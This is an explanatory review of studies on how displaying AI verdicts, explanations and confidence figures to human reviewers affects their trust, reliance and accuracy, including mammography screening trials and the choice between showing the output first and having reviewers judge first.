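# Showing AI Outputs to Human Reviewers: Effects on Trust and Accuracy

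## What reviewers are shown and how its effect is measured

In AI-assisted review, a person judges an item while seeing a machine's output about it. The person may be a teacher marking an essay, a radiologist reading a scan, a fact-checker, or a rater whose labels a company uses to train and test its AI systems. The output may be a score, a proposed answer, a confidence figure, an explanation or a few sources. The person usually makes the final decision. The hope is that person and machine will catch each other's mistakes, and the worry is that the person will simply go along with the machine. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, which calls relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". The current terms are over-reliance (following the AI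 when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting or ignoring it when it is right).

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study in which raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Raters, recruited through the online panel Prolific, read a user's question, Gemini's reply and one target sentence, then decided whether that sentence was accurate. The researchers built an AI assistant that split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Because the assistant's output came in separate parts, the researchers could show a rater some parts and hide the others.

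In the simplest version, the reviewer saw only search queries and their results. A fuller version added evidence, in the form of word-for-word quotations with links to their pages. Further versions added reasoning, which listed the claims in the sentence and explained how the evidence related to each, then a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, and finally a confidence figure such as "low (65%)". The researchers calculated this figure by running the model 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Another version showed two complete arguments side by side, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate".

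Quotations and verdicts with a percentage attached both count as AI output, but they influence a reviewer to very different degrees. She has to draw her own conclusion from a quotation, whereas a verdict gives her one that she must find a reason to reject.

### When the output appears

In display from the start, the rater sees the AI output beside the item as soon as she opens it. Researchers usually call this the concurrent set-up. In judge-first display, she records an answer before seeing the output and may then revise her answer. Researchers call this sequential, or a judge-advisor system, a term from research on human advisers. In selective display, a rule determines whether she sees the output for each item, such as showing it only where the AI's confidence is high. Routing differs from selective display because its rule determines whose answer counts. For example, Jain and colleagues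 accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and left the remaining 280 sentences to people.

Most experiments use judge-first display. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice at the right moments. Twenty used judge-first display and four used display from the start, with some using both. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many real decisions, nobody records an independent human answer before the AI's output appears. Many reviewers therefore work under a different schedule from the one researchers have measured best. Researchers use judge-first display partly because a recorded first answer makes the AI's effect much easier to see.

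### Trust and reliance

Researchers can measure trust in an AI by asking people about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate their agreement with four statements, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. Such ratings measure an attitude but not reliance, which is a behaviour and refers to how far a reviewer's decisions follow the AI output, regardless of how she feels about it.

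In the same experiment, participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. About half saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. But when participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, those who saw the highlighting switched to the AI's answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for those who didn't. Questionnaires alone would have missed this effect.

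People who report relying more on an AI tend to follow its advice more often, but the link is loose. In a fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about relying on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed its advice, so the questionnaire accounts for about 18% of the variation in what they did. Scores correlated less with use of the AI's explanations (0.26), and participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the research on automation more widely and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low.

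People can even rely heavily on AI that they distrust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they still used it heavily. This evidence comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

Ibrahim and colleagues list factors other than trust that drive reliance, including saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risk and exploring what a system can do. A rater with forty sentences to review may accept a verdict she is unsure of because checking it would take five minutes. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still judge his advice to be the best option available, or may trust him in general but reject a particular suggestion. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that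 trust is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the decision.

Trust still matters. In the hotel-review experiment, more trusting participants accepted more correct advice, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong. Reviewers need calibrated trust, which matches how likely the AI is to be right, both overall and on the item at hand. Calibrating trust on each item is harder, because a reviewer who knows that a system is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which 20% of its verdicts to reject.

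The terminology can be confusing. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) uses "behavioral trust" for a measure of reliance, namely how far people move towards AI advice. Anyone comparing two findings about "trust" has to check what the researchers recorded.

### Accuracy, split by whether the AI was right

The most direct test of a display is whether reviewers make more correct decisions with it than without it. This requires an answer key, which high-quality human raters provided for the Gemini sentences. It also requires more than one overall figure, because a reviewer's accuracy depends on which AI verdicts she follows as well as how many. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten yes-or-no decisions, of which the AI gets seven right. Suppose a person follows the AI on seven decisions and overrides it on three.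 If she overrides the three wrong verdicts, she gets all ten right. If she overrides three correct ones, she gets four right. If she cannot tell good verdicts from bad and follows 70% of each, her expected accuracy is 58%, which is lower than the 70% she would have got by following the AI every time.

Reporting accuracy separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong solves this problem. Jain and colleagues did so for the 280 low-confidence sentences, comparing raters who saw search results and quotations with a separate group who had no help. When the AI's verdict was right, accuracy was 79.3% with help and 71.3% without. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with help and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters never saw the verdict, but the researchers could use it to sort the sentences.

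Sorting by the final verdict is a little crude, as the researchers acknowledge, because an assistant can find a good quotation and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. They also measure over-reliance and under-reliance differently. For over-reliance, they count only the extra errors that raters make compared with unaided raters, but for under-reliance they count every error on a sentence the AI got right, including errors the rater would have made anyway. This makes it almost certain that they will find some under-reliance.

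Comparing separate groups of reviewers cannot show which individuals the AI misled. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes items that all three unaided raters got right and all three assisted raters got wrong, but the two groups were different people.

### Why agreement is not enough

The agreement fraction is how often the reviewer's final answer matches the AI's. It can be calculated without an answer key, but it can be high even when the reviewer does not rely on the AI at all.

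In a hypothetical example, an AI and a human rater each judge whether 100 claims are accurate. The AI is right on 80, and the rater, working alone, is right on 70. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she is right on 56 of the 80 claims the AI gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. The two therefore give the same answer on 62 claims before she sees any AI output: 56 where both are right and 6 where both are wrong. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) holds that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first judgment matches the AI's advice. Real data show the same problem. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably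 between studies.

Only the 38 disagreements are informative. The AI is right on 24 of them and the rater is right on the other 14. Suppose she changes her answer on 18 of the 38 after seeing the AI's verdicts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for the switch fraction, which is the number of switches divided by the number of initial disagreements, or 47% here. This is a better measure than agreement, but it doesn't distinguish switches that correct an error from switches that introduce one.

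Schemmer and colleagues therefore split the disagreements into two groups. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right, and is the share in which she switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which she kept her answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer scores 1 on each. For example, two raters might face the same 38 disagreements and each switch 18 times. Rater A makes 12 good switches and 6 bad ones, while Rater B makes 17 good ones and 1 bad one.

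| Measure | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 80% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | 47% (18 of 38) | 47% (18 of 38) |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% (12 of 24) | 71% (17 of 24) |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% (8 of 14) | 93% (13 of 14) |
| Final accuracy | 76% | 86% |

Rater A and Rater B have identical agreement and switching rates, but Rater A finishes ten points lower. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the same distinction. It compares people with an ideal rational decision-maker facing the same task, and distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Rater A's shortfall against Rater B is entirely of the second kind.

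For comparison, the hotel-review participants who saw a bare verdict scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance and 71.9% on relative self-reliance. They mostly kept their first answers, whether those were right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that their method contributed to this. Committing to an answer may anchor people to it, and having already worked through the item, they may take the AI less seriously than if they had seen its verdict first. Scores from judge-first experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how the same people would behave if they saw the verdict from the start. In that setup people give no first answer, so researchers can't calculate either measure directly and instead use split accuracy and a comparison group.

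Leaving out the cases where the reviewer and the AI initially agree can also hide an effect of the AI's output. When the AI confirms a wrong answer, the reviewer may stop looking for the mistake. For a similar reason, Campagner and colleagues count a change in the reviewer's confidence as AI influence, even when her decision doesn't change.

### Weight of advice

Many reviewers give a number instead of a yes or no, such as a grade, a price or a probability. For them the usual measure is weight of advice, which is the distance the reviewer moved divided by the distance she would have had to move to match the AI:

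weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the reviewer first puts the chance that a claim is accurate at 40%, and the AI's figure is 80%. If she settles on 60%, the weight is 0.5. Staying at 40% gives 0 and adopting 80% gives 1. A final estimate of 90% is past the AI's figure and gives 1.25, while dropping to 30% gives −0.25 because she has moved away from the advice. The sign is worth keeping because without it, as in a version Campagner and colleagues list that uses absolute distances, a ten-point move away from the AI scores the same as a ten-point move towards it.

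The formula becomes unstable when the two estimates are very close, because it then divides by a number near zero. Ahn and colleagues dropped every case where the estimates were less than 15 points apart, partly because participants could move the slider only in steps of five.

Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether people's answers are correct. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Telling participants the real outcome after each prediction raised the weight they gave the AI in both experiments. Accuracy improved much less, and in the second experiment the improvement was indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because feedback also made extreme answers more common, and these tended to hurt accuracy. The share of answers that overshot the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to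 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%.

### The break-even rule

Split accuracy makes it possible to say how good an AI must be before showing its output is worthwhile. Let p be the share of items on which the AI is right. On those items, suppose display adds g percentage points to reviewers' accuracy. On the rest, suppose it costs them l points. The average change is then

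p × g − (1 − p) × l

and this is above zero only when

p > l / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. It depends only on the changes in reviewers' accuracy, not on their unaided accuracy, which can differ between the two sets of items.

For example, Rater A is right on 70% of claims when she works alone. When she sees the AI's verdict, she is right on 85% of the claims the AI gets right and 40% of the claims it gets wrong. So g is 15 points, l is 30 points, and the break-even AI accuracy is 30/45, or two thirds. If the AI is right 80% of the time, her accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%, six points better than working alone. If the AI is right 60% of the time, her accuracy is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 40% = 67%, three points worse, even though the AI is right more often than not.

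The gain g and the loss l both depend on how accurate the reviewer is alone. The gain comes from items she would have got wrong and the loss from items she would have got right, so a more accurate reviewer has less to gain and more to lose. For a reviewer who is right 90% of the time alone but has Rater A's habits (50% relative AI reliance and 57% relative self-reliance), g falls to 5, l rises to about 39, and break-even rises to roughly 89%.

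If a display doesn't lower reviewers' accuracy when the AI is wrong, it has no break-even point and helps at any level of AI accuracy. The search results and quotations in the Gemini study come close to this. They raised reviewers' accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong.

The rule also helps in interpreting experiments, because researchers often include far more AI errors than reviewers would meet in practice. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that is right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of those participants saw. Among participants who saw only its verdict, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, a drop too small to mean much. Reweighting the same gains and losses to an AI that is right 86% of the time would have shown an improvement.

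Clearing the break-even point means only that reviewers do better with the AI's output displayed than without it. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the human and AI together to outperform either alone. Rater A reaches 76% with an AI that would have scored 80% by itself, because she corrects 8 of its wrong verdicts but overturns 12 of its right ones. Rater B beats the AI by correcting 13 and overturning 7. The break-even rule also treats every error as equally bad, which a radiologist weighing a missed tumour against a false alarm would not accept.

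Its biggest assumption, that g and l stay fixed as the AI's accuracy changes, is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and others in which people quickly came to over-rely on high-performing automation and under-relied on poor systems. Suppose the AI in Rater A's case improves from 80% to 90%. With g and l unchanged, her accuracy should rise from 76% to 80.5%. If the AI's better record leads her to check less, and her accuracy on its remaining mistakes falls from 40% to 10%, her overall accuracy rises only to 77.5%, a third of the expected improvement. The reweighting of the hotel-review result from 50% to 86% is open to the same objection, since participants who saw fewer errors might have handled each one worse. A break-even figure is most reliable near the AI accuracy at which it was measured.

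## The case for showing the AI's output from the start

On many review tasks, the AI is already more accurate than the people checking it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) had people watch contestants talk to each other on the TV game show *Golden Balls* and predict how they would behave. The viewers had limited success, and algorithms did significantly better. People who favour showing the AI's output from the start argue that hiding such output leaves a reviewer with less information and makes her spend time working out answers that were already available.

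Supporters of showing the AI's output from the start also defend reviewers who go along with it. Following an adviser that is usually right is sensible, even though it will sometimes lead to a mistake. The economist Jason Collins makes this argument in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025), against researchers who treat such mistakes as evidence of a bias.

### Following advice and anchoring

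Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgment. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. Letting the wheel affect the answer was a mistake because its number had nothing to do with the question. An AI's verdict is usually relevant to the question under review, so a reviewer who is influenced by it is not necessarily making the same mistake.

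In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to AI advice by testing whether extra time weakens the anchor. Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen from the start. To make the workers rely on the AI, the researchers told them it was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which that was true. On the full test data, it was 66.5% accurate. The researchers also reversed eight of its predictions in the 36 trials that followed, so the predictions shown were right only 58.3% of the time. They measured anchoring by how often workers agreed with the AI.

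Collins objects that these workers had good reason to agree. The researchers had told them the AI was accurate, and the practice cases had confirmed it. Rastogi and colleagues' own model of a reviewer helps to make his point precise. If the AI is equally accurate on passes and fails, the model reduces to

odds that the AI's answer is right = odds of that answer on her own reading × (a / (1 − a))^β

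where a is the AI's accuracy and β is the weight she gives its answer. A rational reviewer has a β of 1, and Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as a β above 1. Suppose a worker's own reading makes her 65% sure that a student will pass, and the AI predicts a fail. If the AI is 85% accurate, the chance of a fail is 75% and she should switch. If it is 58.3% accurate, the chance is only 43% and she should keep her answer. So a worker who believes the researchers and reasons perfectly will switch when she shouldn't. Anyone who judged her by the AI's true accuracy would conclude that her β was about 5.

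In a second experiment, the researchers again told workers that the AI was 85% accurate, though its accuracy on the main task was around 60%. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who didn't. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of harm from anchoring bias. Collins replies that any use of imperfect advice has this effect, and that workers could have avoided it only by ignoring the AI completely. When the AI was right, workers who saw its predictions did markedly better. Overall accuracy was about the same with or without the AI.

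Rastogi and colleagues defend the false accuracy figure as realistic, because an AI often performs worse on new cases than on the ones its developers tested. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, answers that researchers can't study a bias after giving people good reason to trust the AI. The defence does show that the mistakes could happen outside the laboratory. But if a wrong accuracy figure causes them, the obvious remedy is to give reviewers the correct figure, which delaying the output would not do.

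Reviewers may still use advice badly, even though Collins's criticism shows that this experiment can't establish that they do. Rastogi and colleagues also describe anchoring as a failure to explore alternatives. A reviewer might look less carefully at an item after seeing a verdict on it, and agreement rates can't show whether she did. Collins himself thinks the more common problem is that people follow good advice too little. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, for example, people using a 90%-accurate lie detector reached only 76% accuracy.

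### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, or to AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer.

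The radiologists saw two kinds of AI output at different times. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which was visible from the start in the worklist and on the image monitor. For scores of 8 and above, it also marked suspicious areas on the image. These marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to read the image before turning them on. This was close to judge-first display for the marks, although the radiologists did not have to record a decision before seeing them.

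The trial's designers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) call a "beneficial bias" in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 examinations with a score of 10, but in only one in 5,000 with a score of 7 or below. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. The chance that the shadow means cancer is then about 61% with a score of 10 and about 0.4% with a score of 7 or below. A radiologist who treated the two shadows alike would ignore useful information. The contrast is smaller if the software gave the high score because of that same shadow, since this calculation would then count the same evidence twice.

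The radiologists often went against the software's suggestions. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the AI had made an obvious mistake, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. This helps explain why radiologists detected 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262) with only seven more false alarms (772 against 765).

The trial changed several things at once, so it is harder to say how much of the gain came from displaying the AI's output. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, went to one radiologist instead of two. This rule accounts for the 44% fall in the number of readings, so the saving is not evidence that seeing AI output makes a radiologist faster. The rule probably doesn't explain the extra cancers found, either. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*,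 Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so removing one should have lowered detection slightly. More plausible alternatives to display are the instruction to recall the highest-risk women and the separate worklist for high-risk examinations, which showed radiologists where to concentrate.

*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes a Spanish screening programme in which two radiologists still read every examination but could see the same software's findings as they read. According to Hernström and colleagues, detection on mammograms there rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, while recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. This suggests that showing the AI's output can raise detection without changing the number of readers, but the comparison was with matched women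 from an earlier period, not a randomized group. Two other studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found gains of only 4–5%. In the Swedish study, the AI sent high-scoring cases to a meeting of two radiologists, who saw its output there. Hernström and colleagues suggest that their larger gain may come from showing AI information during the reading itself, but add that the difference in software could also explain it.

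AI information therefore probably accounts for most of the extra cancers detected, but the trial can't show how much the score, the marks and the recall instruction each contributed. The trial also had no group that saw the score only after a first reading, so it supports showing AI output over showing none but doesn't test when to show it.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. Cancers that appeared between screenings, or within two years of the last one, fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. AI screening led to about 11 fewer of these cancers, while 76 more were found at screening. If the two groups started with similar amounts of cancer, most of the extra cancers would not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues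 report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and that detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

### ChatGPT's advice and other people's

Following AI advice is sensible only if people weight it roughly according to its accuracy. The experiment in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) lets us check whether they do. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 news articles in which GPT-2, an early language model, had written anywhere from 0% to 100% of the text and people had written the rest. The students estimated the human-written percentage of each article, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (GPT-4) or another student, and then gave a final answer. Their pay depended on their accuracy.

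| | Advice from ChatGPT | Advice from another student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first estimate | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of the advice | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Weight of advice | 0.592 | 0.326 |
| Accuracy of final estimate | 73.4% | 72.7% |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average distance from the right answer, and always answering 50 would have scored 60.3%. The students' first estimates were about as good as the advice from either source. When two estimates are equally good and their errors differ, averaging them usually cancels some of the error, so it is sensible to give the advice a weight of around 0.5. Students who saw ChatGPT's advice gave it close to that weight, while those who saw another student's advice gave it too little, although it was almost as accurate.

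The extra weight that students gave ChatGPT's advice probably explains more of its advantage over other students' advice than its quality does. The average difference in quality was only 0.2 points. Fu and Hanaki conclude that quality was the main reason, and across individual answers, better advice did lead to larger improvements. The extra weight also meant that poor advice from ChatGPT was less likely than poor advice from another student to lead to an improvement.

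In further sessions in 2025, the researchers added advice from linguistics experts. Students gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.551, compared with 0.505 for ChatGPT's, even though the experts' estimates were less accurate (69.2% against 72.2%). Unlike the students, the experts were not paid for accuracy. The students in these sessions did not know how accurate either source was and seem to have relied on reputation. This led them to give ChatGPT a reasonable weight on this task, but they would have given the same weight to a worse system with the same name. All of these students answered before seeing any advice, so the experiments measure how far people follow AI, not how seeing its answer first affects them.

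### Better than the person, worse than the AI

The main qualification to the case for display comes from studies that also test the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

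Both results can be true because the second comparison is the stricter test, complementarity. Whenever the AI is the stronger one, the gain over the better of the two is smaller than the gain over the person by exactly the AI's lead over that person. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same research team, which used an AI of the same accuracy for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
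|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The wider data show the same pattern. When the person was better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but 0.74 better than the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

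This is a problem for the case for showing the AI's output. The first premise of that case is that the AI is often more accurate than the reviewer, but when it is, it also tends to do better alone than with her. An organization that is free to let the AI decide, and cares only about average accuracy, would often do better to use the AI's verdicts directly. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with the person working alone, and showing the output does well by that comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a reviewer may be worth keeping, even if average accuracy falls somewhat, if she catches rare but very harmful errors.

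The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As of October 2026, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and the AI alone. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger effects. The 0.35 shortfall is based on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. The papers cover writing and other creative work as well as review, and neither meta-analysis tested whether results depend on when people see the AI's output.

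## The case for judging first and seeing the output afterwards

People who want reviewers to judge first usually agree that AI output is useful, but they object to showing it before the reviewer has formed her own view. They argue that if she sees the AI's verdict early, she will stay too close to it and have a reason to stop looking. If she has to record an answer first, she must work through the item herself, so she has her own reasons to weigh against the AI's verdict when it differs from hers.

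The main objection to judging first is that a reviewer's own written answer can also anchor her. Once she has committed to it, she may defend it even when the AI is right. Judging first would then make her follow the AI less without making her any better at knowing when to follow it. Independent thinking and stubbornness both lower agreement with the AI, so telling them apart requires separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

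### How an early output could do harm

Following an accurate AI is often rational, as Collins argues, so evidence of harmful anchoring has to show that people follow it more than they should. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, makes that comparison. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays with varying access to an AI's predictions and to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Without the AI, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most informative. When they saw both the history and the AI's predictions, those were the cases in which their assessments moved further from a fully informed benchmark.

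A rational radiologist would also give the patient's history less weight once she had more information about the image from an AI. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as this would justify. The radiologists remained active, but they engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. This is good evidence that seeing an output early can cut short a reviewer's search, though it doesn't show that judging first would prevent this.

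*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two schedules directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it after making provisional diagnoses. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or above. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so a careful radiologist should treat the two much alike. Yet crossing the threshold made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding when they saw the output from the start, and 11 points more likely when they judged first.

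The judge-first radiologists rarely revised their diagnoses, so most of their 11-point increase probably came from the X-rays themselves. The remaining 13 points or so would then be the triangle's additional influence on radiologists who saw it from the start. That influence was mostly on findings that needed no urgent care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it at almost the same rate (67% for those who saw the triangle from the start and 65% for those who judged first), perhaps because radiologists were more careful with those diagnoses.

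### Defending the first answer

The same experiment also provides evidence that reviewers stick to their first judgments. After seeing the AI's output, the judge-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research on why people resist reversing a decision. People dislike wasting effort, look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and tend to feel more regret after a reversal, even when it leads to a better outcome. A simpler explanation is that reconsidering a finding takes work, because the radiologist has to reopen a finished analysis.

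Radiologists were 91% accurate overall when they saw the AI's output from the start and 90% accurate when they judged first, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. It is more useful to compare accuracy on the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree. When the AI was right about these, radiologists were 96% accurate if they saw its output from the start and 94% accurate if they judged first. When it was wrong, they were 62% and 66% accurate, respectively.

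The break-even rule can also compare two schedules. Compared with judging first, showing the output from the start raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. Showing it from the start is therefore more accurate overall if the AI is right on more than 4/(2 + 4), or two thirds, of items, and judging first is more accurate below that. With so few radiologists, differences this small could be due to chance, so the exact threshold means little. But the pattern is what one would expect if judging first simply weakened the AI's influence, whether the AI was right or wrong.

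### Cognitive forcing

The idea of using judge-first display to reduce over-reliance comes from medicine. Doctors often misdiagnose patients because they rely on mental shortcuts, not because they lack knowledge. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts the shortcut at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a pause before the diagnosis or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI assistance in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely weigh each AI suggestion on its merits and instead follow the AI according to their general view of its competence.

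In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some worked without AI. Others immediately saw an AI's suggestion and explanation, and one version added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they clicked a button to see the suggestion, recorded an answer before seeing it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

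The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with immediate display but didn't eliminate it. Workers gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who score high on Need for Cognition, a measure of motivation to think hard. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that Buçinca and colleagues reported the on-demand results together with those of the other forcing designs. The experiment therefore supports making people think about AI suggestions, but it is weaker evidence for any one way of doing so.

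### Wrong advice in mock trials

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials there see the system's rating first, then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its first two ratings fitted the statements, but the third contradicted them. One group saw each rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

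On the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of the judge-first group gave an accurate judgment of their own, compared with 36.8% of the people who had already seen the AI's rating. So the wrong rating lowered accuracy even after it was no longer on screen. But the 66.2% measures how well people did without any AI. Once the judge-first group saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% among people who saw the rating first and were deciding whether to confirm it.

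Of the 74 people in the judge-first group, only 10 adopted the wrong rating outright, 32 kept or returned to the right answer, and the other 32 chose "medium", the only option in between. This looks more like people compromising with an adviser than defending an answer they had written down.

The second experiment used 260 people and clearer testimony, and the AI was again wrong on a third of the cases, this time three of nine. When the testimony in those three cases pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had seen it. Once both groups could see the rating, however, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the other group got all three cases right.

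Judging first therefore preserved a view that the AI had not influenced, but the AI could still influence the final decision. To benefit, an organization would have to keep the first judgment and use it, and Agudo and colleagues suggest that a human auditor or committee should settle disagreements. They also describe an experiment by Green and Chen that favoured judging first, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People who recorded a prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate, although Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal.

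### Two experiments with physicians

The strongest support for judging first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin et al., 2025), in which physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some received AI advice along with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Physicians who received advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate and the best calibrated, meaning their confidence most closely matched their chance of being right. Those without advice performed worst.

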